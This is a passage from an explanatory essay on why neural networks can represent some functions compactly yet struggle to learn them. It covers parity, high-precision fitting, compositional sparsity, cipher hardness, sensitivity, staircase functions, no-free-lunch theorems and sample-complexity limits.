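This is not a polynomial of any degree, although the energy of each type is quadratic. Transforming the data can also make a function harder to approximate. For example, an encrypted recording contains the same information as the original, but encryption is designed to destroy the relation between neighbouring readings.

The argument is also mainly about what a network can represent, rather than what it will learn. Lin and colleagues would not expect a trained network to reproduce even a simple Hamiltonian exactly, because the data are limited, perfect accuracy requires infinitely large weights, and gradient descent may not find the best parameters.

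### Small networks that training does not find

Nye and Saxe (2018), in *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?*, tested this last problem on two functions that small deep networks can compute. One was parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. If each 1 is written as −1 and each 0 as +1, parity is the product of the inputs, so it is a special case of the multiplication problem.

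Researchers set the parameters of a deep network by hand so that it computed parity exactly, then added random noise to the parameters and trained the network on 100 million random inputs. Training restored the solution when the noise was small, but the error stayed high when the noise was larger or the network started from ordinary random parameters. Training from typical random starts failed even when the network had only the connections that the solution uses.

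Rolnick and Tegmark's success at multiplying 20 numbers doesn't contradict this, because those numbers were positive. Raising any one of them raises the product, so a network can improve by learning about one input at a time. With parity, a network that takes account of 31 bits out of 32 still does no better than guessing, so gradient descent gets no useful signal until the network is nearly right.

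The second function was the Fourier transform. Since it involves only weighted sums, Nye and Saxe could calculate the average error over all possible inputs exactly, which is equivalent to having unlimited data. They also rewarded the network for using few connections. Networks that started close to the fast Fourier transform recovered it, but those that started at random did not find a solution with comparably few connections, and a shortage of examples can't explain this failure.

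### Fitting formulas to many decimal places

To measure how much accuracy training loses, *Precision Machine Learning* (Michaud, Liu and Tegmark, 2022) fits networks to formulas from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. The examples contain no noise, so only the rounding of 64-bit arithmetic would limit a perfect fit, leaving a relative error of about 10⁻¹⁶.

Some of their results support the idea that physics makes functions easier to approximate. They compared ReLU networks with a standard method that joins known points with flat pieces. The standard method suffers from the curse of dimensionality, because its error shrinks as N^(−2/d) with N parameters and d inputs. With six inputs, cutting the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as many parameters. The networks, at least while they were fairly small, often improved as if there were only two inputs, so the same cut took only ten times as many.

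Michaud and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the formulas. For example, the product x₁x₂x₃ can be computed in two steps with two inputs each, a property related to compositional sparsity. To test this explanation, they built networks with a separate part for each step of a formula. These did only slightly better than ordinary networks, which suggests that the ordinary networks had learned much of the structure without having it built in.

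Training lost a lot of accuracy on another formula, the sum x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃. This sum needs three multiplication gates, so a network with 12 hidden neurons can represent it almost perfectly. But the error of the trained networks fell gradually as the networks grew, and stayed at least ten orders of magnitude above the rounding limit. If training had found the best parameters, the error would have dropped sharply once the network had 12 neurons.

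Rounding probably accounts for part of that gap. A precise gate needs a small λ, so it subtracts nearly equal numbers and then magnifies their rounding errors by dividing by λ². With the exponential function and inputs near 1, the best λ is around 10⁻⁴, which gives an error of about 10⁻⁸. Other functions can give smaller errors. But even with improved training, Michaud and colleagues reached an error of about 10⁻⁴ on this formula, so most of the gap must come from training.

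They traced the difficulty to how the error depends on the parameters. Near a good solution, the low-error region resembles a long, narrow canyon. The gradient points mainly at the steep walls, so ordinary training moves the parameters from side to side instead of along the floor. An older method called BFGS also estimates the curvature of the error, which lets it move along the canyon.

They then added boosting, as in boosted trees, by training a second network on the first one's errors, scaled up to a normal size. On functions of one input, BFGS alone reached an error of about 10⁻⁷, and boosting reduced it to as little as 10⁻¹⁴. On the six-input sum, the two techniques together only reduced the error from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴. BFGS is also impractical for large networks, because the size of its table of curvatures is the square of the number of parameters, or a trillion entries for a million parameters.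 For one or two inputs, Michaud and colleagues recommend joining the points with pieces of polynomials instead of using a network, which can reach the rounding limit.

### Later attempts at high precision

Wang and Lai (2023) later trained longer sequences of networks in *Multi-stage Neural Networks*. They report that it is hard to get a single network's error below about 10⁻⁵, while a sequence can nearly reach the rounding limit of about 10⁻¹⁶. The errors left by one network usually oscillate faster than the original function, and networks are slow to learn fast oscillations, so they rescale the next network's inputs to make the oscillations slower. According to *Spectrum-Informed Multistage Neural Networks* (2024), the results at the rounding limit apply to functions of one input.

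Mulle, Kang and Gong (2025), in *HiPreNets*, applied the approach to problems with more inputs. If the largest error after stage i is eᵢ, and the next network fits the rescaled errors to within εᵢ, then

eᵢ₊₁ = εᵢeᵢ.

Eight stages that each cut the error a hundredfold would reduce it from 1 to 10⁻¹⁶. On five Feynman formulas with two to six inputs, the method came close to the rounding limit in some cases but not others. Mulle and colleagues write that a stage may fail because the remaining errors oscillate too fast for a network of that size, because training gets stuck, or because the largest error lies between the training examples. These reasons match the three sources of error in any fitted model.

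They also trained a surrogate for a power system described by 20 variables. It is 238 times as fast as a simulation at predicting the system's state five seconds ahead. However, the simulation used the forward Euler method, one of the simplest available, so the speedup might be smaller against a more efficient solver.

Some of the most precise results come from networks trained without examples of the answer. In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025) looked for solutions of fluid equations in which quantities such as the steepness of the flow become infinite. They trained each network to minimise the amount by which its output violated an equation. They also built in known symmetries and the way the solution fades at great distances, so the networks didn't have to learn them.

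Wang, Bennani and their co-authors trained in stages, used a method based on curvature, and reduced the largest violation to about 10⁻¹³ for two solutions of a simplified one-dimensional model, which is precise enough for a computer-assisted proof. For harder two-dimensional equations, the largest violations ranged from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁷. Earlier networks had typically reached about 10⁻³. The researchers developed each network for one particular solution and do not claim that the method is faster than a conventional solver.

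Better training also helps with very simple targets. *SUPN* (2025) fitted networks to the function |x| and reached a lower error in far fewer rounds with a more elaborate curvature-based method than with BFGS or ordinary training. But the problem remains. *Comparison of neural and spline representations for physics-informed learning* (October 2026) used networks to solve Poisson's equation, which describes electric fields and steady temperatures. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic cut the error about tenfold. Doubling the neurons in each layer from 32 to 64, which nearly quadruples the number of parameters, reduced it only slightly, so network size was probably not the main limit.

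## Do functions that people design share this simplicity?

A courier has to work out each price quickly, and that requirement alone makes the pricing function simple enough for a compact network to represent. There is no physical reason for the function to resemble a low-order polynomial, though, because the courier chose the pricing rule and could have chosen almost any other.

### Functions made of small steps

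Suppose the price of sending a parcel depends on its length, width, height, weight and the distance it travels. The courier's program multiplies the three dimensions in centimetres and divides by 5,000 to get a "volume weight" in kilograms. It takes the larger of this and the actual weight, then looks up the price for that weight and distance. A 3 kg parcel measuring 40 by 30 by 20 cm has a volume weight of 4.8 kg, so the customer pays for 4.8 kg.

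A diagram of this function would have a dot for each quantity. Arrows would run from length, width and height to volume weight, from volume weight and actual weight to chargeable weight, and from chargeable weight and distance to price. The function has five inputs, but no step has more than three. With ten levels for each quantity, one table for the whole function would need 100,000 entries, while separate tables for the three steps would need 1,000 + 100 + 100 = 1,200.

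This property is called compositional sparsity. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define a function of d inputs as compositionally sparse if it is a composition of simpler functions that each depend on at most c variables, where c stays the same as d grows. The number of simpler functions must also grow no faster than some polynomial in d, such as d² or d³. The definition only makes sense for a family of functions with increasing d, because any single function meets it if c is large enough.

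Compositional sparsity removes the curse of dimensionality from the size of the network. According to Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, a network with one hidden layer needs about ε^(−d/s) parameters to reach an error of ε, where s measures the smoothness of the function. A deep network whose connections follow the diagram needs about

Σᵥ ε^(−dᵥ/sᵥ),

where the sum runs over the steps v, and dᵥ and sᵥ are the number of inputs and the smoothness of each step. Take 1,000 inputs, an error of 0.1 and s = 1. Ignoring constants, the first formula gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰ parameters. If the function combines its inputs in pairs, the second gives 999 steps of 100 parameters each, or about 100,000.

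### Every fast program qualifies

Poggio and Fraser also state a theorem that every efficiently computable function, designed or not, is compositionally sparse. A function is efficiently computable if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute it in a number of steps that is at most polynomial in the size of the input. If the inputs are real numbers, the change in the output must also be at most some fixed multiple of the change in the input.

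It took a few attempts to state and prove the claim precisely. Poggio and Fraser referred to an earlier memo for the proof. Poggio and Xu later wrote in *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (2025) that some earlier statements "may have been imprecise and thus potentially misleading", and restated them with proofs. Danhofer and colleagues, who include Poggio, then gave a short proof for functions of bits, based on textbook results about circuits.

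A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol. At each step a head reads one cell, may change its symbol, and moves one cell to the left or right. If you copy out the whole tape after every step, one row below another, the content of a cell depends on only three cells in the row above: the same cell and its two neighbours. This is because the head can't jump. A run of T steps reaches about T cells, so computing all the rows takes about T² copies of one small function, and a few logic gates can compute each copy. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), which lists GPT-5 as a co-author, outlines a proof of this kind.

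Danhofer and colleagues start from a smaller circuit with about T log T gates. Some of these gates may have many inputs, so they split each of those into two-input gates. An AND gate with 12 inputs, for example, becomes a tree of 11 two-input AND gates. Each gate is then a function of two variables, and if T is polynomial in the input size, so is the number of gates.

A few neurons can replace each gate. For bits x and y, the ReLU expression max(0, x + y − 1) is 1 only if both are 1, which makes it an AND gate. The expression

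max(0, x + y) − 2 max(0, x + y − 1)

is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Chaining 31 copies of this second gate gives the parity of 32 bits with 62 neurons and no error at all.

Very few functions can be computed with this little work. There are 2¹˒⁰⁴⁸˒⁵⁷⁶ yes-or-no functions of 20 bits, but circuits of 1,000 two-input gates can compute at most about 2²⁴˒⁰⁰⁰ of them. Functions that people design nearly always belong to this minority, because a system such as payroll software has to finish its calculations to be useful. *A Perspective* (Poggio, 2026) therefore treats computability as the general explanation of why compact networks exist. On this view, Lin and colleagues' argument from physics describes one of several sources of easily computed functions.

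The theorem is sound, but it explains less than it may appear to. A polynomial number of gates can still be enormous. If a program takes n³ steps on an n-bit input, then a 10,000-bit input takes T = 10¹² steps, and T log T is about 40 trillion gates. Poggio and Fraser also derive the converse, that compositionally sparse functions are efficiently computable if they are smooth enough, so being compositionally sparse is almost the same as being fast to compute. Price lists, databases and ciphers all have this property, so it can't explain why networks have succeeded with some designed systems and not others.

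Errors can also build up in chains of real-valued steps. If each of L steps has an error of up to ε and can multiply earlier errors by up to K, Poggio's 2025 paper bounds the total error by L·K^(L−1)·ε. With 30 steps and K = 2, the bound is 16 billion times ε. Guaranteeing a total error of at most 1% would require each step to be accurate to about 6 × 10⁻¹³, but the error of a single trained network is seldom below 10⁻⁵. The bound describes the worst case, and many real chains shrink errors instead of magnifying them.

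### Why people build in parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962) gives a different reason to expect structure in complex systems. He describes two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When Hora is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

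If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Tempus finishes only about 43 watches in every million attempts, because 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.000043. Hora completes a unit nine times out of ten. Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, which is still enough to ruin Tempus.

Simon concludes that the complex systems around us tend to consist of stable parts within parts, since other kinds rarely get finished. Such systems are often what he calls nearly decomposable, meaning the links within each part are much stronger than the links between parts. In a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions within them, the temperature evens out inside each room in a few hours but takes days to even out across the building. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others over a few hours, and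 one thermometer per room is enough to predict how temperatures change over several days.

Near-decomposability is a stronger condition than compositional sparsity because it limits how much the parts affect one another as well as how many inputs each step has. It is also less certain, since Simon supports it with examples from firms, books, chemistry and biology rather than a survey. He also warns against taking the watchmaker's figures literally as an account of evolution. Still, it seems to describe most large software well. Programmers also get interrupted, and they write and test programs in modules that exchange little information.

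### Ciphers have compact networks that nobody can find

Even when a compact network exists, finding it can be infeasible, as Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in 1986. They studied functions that depend on a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute such a function quickly, so it has a compact circuit and therefore a compact network. Without the key, no program that runs in polynomial time can distinguish the function's outputs from coin tosses, even if it can choose the inputs.

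A learner that could predict new outputs better than chance could tell them apart from random ones, so no learner running in polynomial time can succeed, whether it is a neural network, a decision tree or a method not yet invented. Danhofer and colleagues state that some classes of circuits with polynomially many gates are not learnable in polynomial time in any representation.

More examples would not help. Suppose the key has 128 bits and each example shows one bit of output. Every wrong key matches a given example about half the time, so after 200 examples the expected number of wrong keys that fit them all is 2¹²⁸⁻²⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The examples therefore identify the function. The approximation error is zero and the estimation error is nearly zero, but the optimisation error remains because nobody can search 2¹²⁸ keys.

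The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse for typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, since there is no known fast method for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P does not equal NP. Still, much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

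This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that payroll systems are hard to learn. It does rule out any general argument that a function is easy to learn because it is fast to compute. Poggio's 2026 paper comes close to making that argument when it lists tractable training among the benefits of compositional sparsity because the number of parameters is not exponential. But a network that computes a cipher also has few parameters, and ciphers are hard to learn. Poggio and Fraser are more cautious. They leave open whether training can find a network that matches the structure of the function, and suggest that discovering this structure may be the main challenge in machine learning.

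The 2026 paper makes one testable prediction. If trained transformers consist of functions with few inputs, researchers should be able to delete most of the weights in their feed-forward layers with little loss of performance. Poggio cites early evidence that some language models keep working after losing up to 99% of their weights. That would fit the theory, but a network much larger than its task requires might also keep working after such cuts.

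### Parity by hand

Parity, which Nye and Saxe's networks failed to learn from random starts, shows the same difficulty and is simple enough to work out on paper. Electricians build it into stairwells. If three switches control one light, flipping any of them turns the light on or off, so the light is on when an odd number of switches are up:

| Switch A | Switch B | Switch C | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
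| down | down | down | off |
| down | down | up | on |
| down | up | down | on |
| down | up | up | off |
| up | down | down | on |
| up | down | up | off |
| up | up | down | off |
| up | up | up | on |

In the four rows where A is up, the light is on twice and off twice. In the two rows where A and B are both up, it is on once and off once. Knowing the positions of two of the three switches therefore doesn't help predict whether the light is on. With any number of switches, knowing all but one doesn't help either, because the last one can always reverse the answer.

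Now suppose a panel has 30 switches, 15 of which control the light, and we have a long record of random settings and results. There are 155,117,520 ways to choose 15 switches from 30, and identifying only 14 of the right ones doesn't help predict the light.

Gradient descent faces the same problem. Write up as +1 and down as −1, and let y be the product of the 15 relevant inputs, which gives the state of the light. To reduce the squared error of a network f, training changes each parameter θ in proportion to the average of

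(y − f) · ∂f/∂θ.

Only the average of y · ∂f/∂θ, which we call the signal, depends on which switches matter. We write g for ∂f/∂θ. The products for two different sets of switches are uncorrelated, because multiplying the two products together leaves only the switches that are in one set but not the other, and the product of those switches averages zero. The squares of the signals for all possible sets therefore add up to no more than the average of g². There are 155,117,520 possible sets, so the typical signal is at most 1/12,455 of the typical size of g.

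Training estimates this average from a sample, and with m examples the random noise is about 1/√m of the size of g. So at a given point in training, it takes about 155 million examples for the signal to match the noise. With 16 switches, eight of them relevant, there are only 12,870 sets, and about that many examples would be enough.

Parity is easy to learn from correct records if you already know that the answer is a parity, because each record is then a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For the panel of 30 switches, 40 random records determine the solution more than 99.9% of the time, and a computer finds it instantly. This method fails if some of the records are wrong, and no fast replacement is known.

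In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) tested how well ordinary training learns parities when half of the inputs are relevant. Simple feed-forward networks reliably learned 16-input parities from 8,000 examples and 22-input parities from 80,000. The 8,000 examples cover only about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs, so the networks had found the rule rather than memorised the answers.

A small transformer also learned 16 inputs from 8,000 examples, but extra data could make it worse. With 18 inputs, 80,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, it was right 50.1% of the time on new examples and 50.6% on its own training data. When Paren allowed ten times as many steps, it was right every time. When every step used fresh examples, it failed to learn more than ten inputs within 10,000 steps. In these cases it needed more training time, not more data. The transformer and the simple networks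 differed in size and settings, so the results don't show which design is better in general.

### Sensitivity

Average sensitivity measures how closely a function resembles parity. For each input, count the bits that would change the answer if flipped on their own, then average the counts over all possible inputs:

as(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ (number of bits i for which flipping xᵢ changes f(x)).

If the output is a number between −1 and 1, each flip instead counts as a quarter of the squared change. For 101 bits, some simple functions have these values:

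| Function | Average sensitivity |
|---|---:|
| Parity | 101 |
| Majority (are more than half the bits 1?) | about 8 |
| First bit | 1 |
| Average of all the bits | about 0.01 |

The majority function depends on every bit, but changing a single bit rarely changes the output. Its sensitivity grows only as the square root of the number of bits.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, connected this measure to training. A transformer combines its inputs by weighted averaging, so a single bit in a long input tends to have a tiny effect. To compute parity, the network must magnify that effect, which also magnifies any error in its parameters. They proved that for a wide enough transformer that computes parity, even a tiny random change to the parameters raises the mean squared error to about 1 on sufficiently long inputs. A network that always answered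 0 would do about as well, since the right answers are +1 and −1. Majority does not have this problem, because its sensitivity divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows.

Parity over all the input bits is hard to learn because good parameters occupy a tiny, isolated region that gradient descent can easily miss or leave. The learner doesn't need to find the relevant bits, since every bit matters. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits and found that this region became steadily narrower as the inputs grew longer. For functions that return the majority, the first bit or the average, the region was far wider and changed little with length.

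In another experiment, they generated random functions of 10 bits, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs, and had them fill in the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the true ones, which suggests that transformers tend to learn less sensitive functions when more than one fits the training data. This inductive bias helps when the target function is insensitive but hurts when it is sensitive.

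The theory applies only to very long inputs and to transformers that read the whole input at once. It describes the regions around good solutions but not the path that training takes. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one bit at a time, learn parity easily. Transformers can too if they write down the running parity after each bit.

Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows at most slightly faster than √n, so no such network can compute parity at every length. The proof relies on a single attention layer producing ratios of weighted sums of the input bits. The network's answer therefore depends only on the signs of a few low-degree polynomials, and such functions can't be very sensitive.

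A transformer can compute parity with two layers under some impractical assumptions, and Kozachinskiy and colleagues constructed a four-layer transformer that doesn't need those assumptions. Large language models have dozens of layers, so their difficulty in learning parity from examples must come mainly from training.

### Staircases

Some functions contain large parities and are still easy to learn, because smaller pieces show the way. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues called them staircase functions in 2021. With inputs of +1 and −1, a simple one is

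y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The last term is a parity of three inputs, and on its own it would be uncorrelated with each of them. In the staircase, the average of y·x₁ is 1, while the average for every other single input is zero, so a learner can identify x₁ first. It can then multiply x₁ by each of the other inputs to find x₁x₂ in the same way, and repeat the step to find x₁x₂x₃.

With 30 inputs and ten steps, this takes at most 30 + 29 + … + 21 = 255 trials. Without the lower steps, the learner would have to search the 30,045,015 possible sets of ten inputs.

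Danhofer and colleagues report that gradient descent can learn staircases in polynomial time, at least when it trains specially designed networks one layer at a time. According to Paren, later work found that a staircase-like condition is necessary and nearly sufficient for two-layer networks to learn functions of a few relevant inputs. Danhofer and colleagues caution that these results mostly cover shallow or heavily restricted networks and training methods that engineers seldom use.

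Simon's paper illustrates the difference with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. Trying combinations blindly takes 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 attempts are enough. Simon was writing about evolution and human problem solving, but the comparison with training seems apt, because the lower steps of a staircase show partial progress as the clicks do, while parity gives no such sign.

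The comparison also shows a gap in the argument from nearly independent parts. To compute the parity of 32 bits, one circuit can handle the first 16 and another the last 16, and each needs to pass on only one bit. An engineer can build and test the two halves separately, but someone who sees only the inputs and the final answer gets no sign that they have one half right. A modular design makes a system easy to build, but it makes the system easy to learn from its inputs and outputs only if each module's effect on the output can be detected separately.

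### Which designed systems are like parity, and which are like staircases?

Researchers have mostly studied these functions with artificial data, and the works above do not measure where real designed systems fall. The following judgements are therefore inferences from how the systems work and how well networks have modelled them.

Designers make some systems resemble parity on purpose. A good cipher changes about half of its output bits when any input bit changes. Card issuers choose the last digit of a payment card number so that mistyping any single digit makes the number invalid. Memory chips and networks use parity itself to detect errors. Nobody should expect a program to learn a cipher from the cipher's inputs and outputs, but a program can easily learn a simple checksum if it knows the checksum's general form.

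Strict rules in databases can have a similar effect. Klein and Hoffart's classifiers could not detect broken rules from single columns and pairs of columns, much as no partial set of switches predicts the light. But Klein and Hoffart built their databases to have this property.

Exact arithmetic lies in between. When a computer adds two random binary numbers, the digit in the leading position has an average sensitivity of about 4, however long the numbers are, because most carries soon stop. A network could do well on random sums and still fail on the rare ones with a long carry, such as 9,999 + 1 in decimal. Multiplication is more sensitive, since roughly half of all single-bit changes to the two numbers change a given digit in the middle of the product.

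Price lists, tax rules and payroll systems look more like staircases. Suppose a company pays £10 extra for an overtime shift, another £5 if the shift is at a weekend, and another £2 if it is also at night. Each rule changes the pay by a noticeable amount, and learning the simpler rules helps a model find the more specific ones. The efficiency of a Google cell is easier still to learn because it is an average over many machines, which may help explain why a small network predicted it so well.

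A function with low sensitivity can still be hard to learn. A check for a 40-bit password rejects all but one of about a trillion inputs, so its average sensitivity is almost zero. A network that rejects every input is almost perfectly accurate but useless for finding the password. Software contains many milder cases, such as a tax rule that applies to one person in a million, and training data drawn from ordinary records may contain no examples of them.

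A computer has no single place on this scale, because it can run programs as simple as a price list or as hard to learn as a cipher. If one-way functions exist, no efficient method can learn the exact behaviour of every program from its inputs and outputs alone. This limit doesn't apply to writing programs. A language model trained on descriptions of a published cipher can write it in a page or two of code, even though no feasible amount of training on the cipher's outputs would enable a network to imitate it.

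## Why does approximation need so many examples?

A few hundred examples are enough to identify a cipher's key, and the difficulty lies in searching for it. But for many other functions, even a learner with unlimited computing power could not tell which of the candidates that fit its examples is the right one. Nautilus' *The Fundamental Limits of Machine Learning* (2016) illustrates this with a puzzle: if 1 + 4 = 5, 2 + 5 = 12 and 3 + 6 = 21, what is 8 + 11? Multiplying the first number by one more than the second gives 96, while adding the previous answer to each new sum gives 40. Both rules fit every example, so only an inductive bias can decide between them.

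### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that no inductive bias is better than any other if all possible functions count equally. Suppose a light has three switches, and an electrician has recorded whether it is on for six of the eight settings. The light could be on or off at each of the other two, which leaves four possibilities. Whatever a learner predicts, it gets both settings right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in the last. Its average accuracy on the unseen settings is therefore 50%, the same as guessing by coin flip. The theorem shows the same for any finite number of inputs and any incomplete set of examples.

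In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines two scientists who choose among the same learning methods. Both test each method on data held back from training, but one picks the most accurate method and the other picks the least accurate. The theorems imply that, averaged over all possible target functions, the two scientists do equally well on new cases.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object to averaging over all functions with equal weight. This treats each unseen case as a fresh coin toss, however many cases came before, so the theorem assumes that learning from examples is impossible. They argue that Wolpert has given no good reason for this assumption.

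Wolpert replies that the uniform average is a mathematical tool, not a belief about the world. Real problems may be far from uniform, but that alone doesn't show that they suit any particular learner. A learner does well only to the extent that its inductive bias matches the problems people give it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the weaker claim that every learner working from data alone does badly on some target on which another learner does well. This claim needs no averaging. In one textbook version, where the examples cover at most half of the possible inputs, every learner has some target on which its expected error exceeds 25%, although another learner gets that target perfectly right. Many standard methods also ask the user for a model, such as "a straight line" or "a network of this shape". Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that theory can then justify a method as a good way of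 finding the best line or network, whether or not the user chose a sensible model.

### Real data are compressible

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems share a structure that a learner can prefer, namely simplicity. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Random data almost never have a short program. The chance that a random string of any length can be shortened by 21 bits or more is less than one in a million.

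Real data behave differently. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of several tables and image collections, and for most of them the result was far shorter than a plain list of the labels. They also rearranged tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into pictures, and networks designed for photographs still learned from them, although neighbouring pixels had no special connection. In another test, language models gave higher probability to number sequences that came from short formulas, and even untrained models did so to some extent.

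A standard inequality connects simplicity to the number of examples. If a rule takes K bits to write down in a suitable code, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on the n examples + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Suppose a learner finds a pay rule of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of code, that fits all its examples. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the rule's error rate on new employees is at most 18.7%. Reducing that limit tenfold, to 1.9%, takes 100 times as many examples, or a million.

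Wolpert had criticised earlier arguments of this kind for assuming that simple functions are more common. They do assume this, but people can test the assumption, and the compression results support it. It should also hold for most engineered systems, because a program is much shorter than a list of all its outputs. Still, the inequality applies only once a learner has found the rule, which can be hard even for a rule as short as parity.

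### The theory-to-practice gap

Simplicity is a vague notion, so mathematicians have also studied the case where a small network can represent the target. We might expect a few examples to be enough in that case, as they are for simple polynomials. A cubic in one variable has four coefficients, and four exact measurements at different points determine it.

*Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) proves that, as the allowed error shrinks, the number of examples needed to find a function can grow faster than the number of parameters a network needs to represent it. This difference is the theory-to-practice gap. Suppose that networks with n non-zero parameters can approximate a function with an error of at most n^(−α). If α is 5, doubling the parameters cuts this bound by a factor of 32. No method can guarantee that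 doubling the examples will do the same for every such function.

Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, later tightened the result. With N exact samples of a function with d inputs, the guaranteed error falls no faster than about

N^(−(1/p + 1/d)),

however large α is. The number p determines how the error is measured. One raises the error at each point to the power p, averages over all points, and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the mean absolute error, and with p = 2 it is the root-mean-square error. As p grows, large errors count for more, until only the worst point matters and 1/p is zero.

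Halving the guaranteed error therefore multiplies the number of samples by at least the following factors, ignoring constants:

| Inputs | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error | Error at the worst point |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.9 | about 10³⁰ |

In this table, the curse of dimensionality affects the worst error but not the average error. Nobody knows whether the formula is exact. Grohs and colleagues leave open whether the true limit is closer to N^(−1/p), which would slightly raise the factors for average error.

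Limits also exist for networks whose input is a whole function, such as the ground's resistance to water at every point. Such an input has no fixed number of dimensions, so the 1/d disappears. Halving the root-mean-square error takes at least four times the samples, and the guaranteed worst-case error doesn't shrink as any power of N. These limits apply to the Fourier neural operator, a network that engineers use as a substitute for fluid simulations.

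### A spike between the samples

The proof relies on a function that is zero everywhere except for a narrow spike. A network needs very few neurons to make one. Let tᵢ be a tent-shaped function of input i, which rises from 0 to 1 at the centre of the spike and falls back to 0 at a distance w on either side. Three ReLU neurons can compute each tent. For d inputs, the spike is

max(0, t₁ + t₂ + … + t_d − (d − 1)).

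At the centre every tent equals 1, so the result is 1. If any input is more than w from the centre, its tent is 0 and the others add up to at most d − 1, so the result is 0. With ten inputs, the network has 31 neurons.

Suppose a team has run a million simulations with ten inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let w be 0.06. A simulation can reveal the spike only if all ten of its inputs lie within 0.06 of the centre. The million simulations together rule out at most

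1,000,000 × 0.12¹⁰ ≈ 0.0006

of the possible centres. For more than 99.9% of centres, every simulation returns exactly zero. A learner would receive the same data if the spike pointed up, pointed down or did not exist, so it must give the same answer each time. Whatever it predicts at the centre, it is wrong by at least the full height of the spike in either the upward or the downward case. Choosing the million points more cleverly doesn't help, because they can't cover more than this small part of the space.

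The two factors in the formula come from the spike's width and height. A spike that just fits between N samples takes up roughly 1/N of the space. Its height therefore has little effect on an average over the whole space, which gives the factor N^(−1/p). The factor N^(−1/d) comes from a limit on the height. The theorem restricts the size of the network's parameters, so a narrower spike must also be lower for small networks to approximate it well.

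A faster computer or a better training method would not help with a hidden spike, because the examples lack the necessary information. The spike therefore causes estimation error, unlike a cipher, which causes optimisation error.

### How many samples does the worst point take?

The formula describes only how fast the error can fall. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, calculated actual numbers. Suppose we know that the target is itself a ReLU network with five inputs, three layers of at most 15 neurons, and no parameter larger than 1. It has only a few hundred parameters. Guaranteeing an error below 1/1,024 at every point still takes at least

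(2 × 15)⁵ = 24.3 million

samples. With ten inputs and layers of up to 30 neurons, the number is 60¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁷. For the root-mean-square error, the number of samples grows only as a power of the number of inputs.

A milder form of the problem appears even with one input. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function. The network's mean absolute error was 0.0028, but its worst error was 0.19, nearly 70 times as large.

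This difference matters to engineers because they often use a surrogate to search for the best design. If the surrogate wrongly predicts very low drag for one odd shape, the search will tend to pick that shape, even if the surrogate is accurate for nearly all the others. The surrogate's average score on test data can still be good, but running the simulator on the chosen design will reveal the mistake.

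Grohs and Voigtlaender conclude that their results "disqualify" deep learning where high accuracy at every point is essential, at least if all we know about the function is that networks can approximate it well. This condition matters because the bound holds for the hardest function to learn in a very broad class, and engineers usually know more about their target than that it belongs to this class. For example, someone who knows that a beam's deflection changes smoothly with its dimensions can rule out a hidden spike. Berner and colleagues make a similar point about polynomials. If a polynomial approximates the target well, one can fit the polynomial first and then convert it into a network.

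Designed rules give less reassurance, because a tax rule that applies to very few people is much like a spike.

### When the function has small parts

The results are much better for functions built from small parts, as long as only the average error matters. In the standard statistical setting, the examples contain random noise, and the target has d inputs and smoothness β, which is roughly the number of its derivatives that stay within fixed bounds. The best possible average squared error after n examples is then about n^(−2β/(2β+d)). Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, showed that if the target is a composition of parts, a suitable deep network can achieve about

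n^(−2β/(2β+t)),

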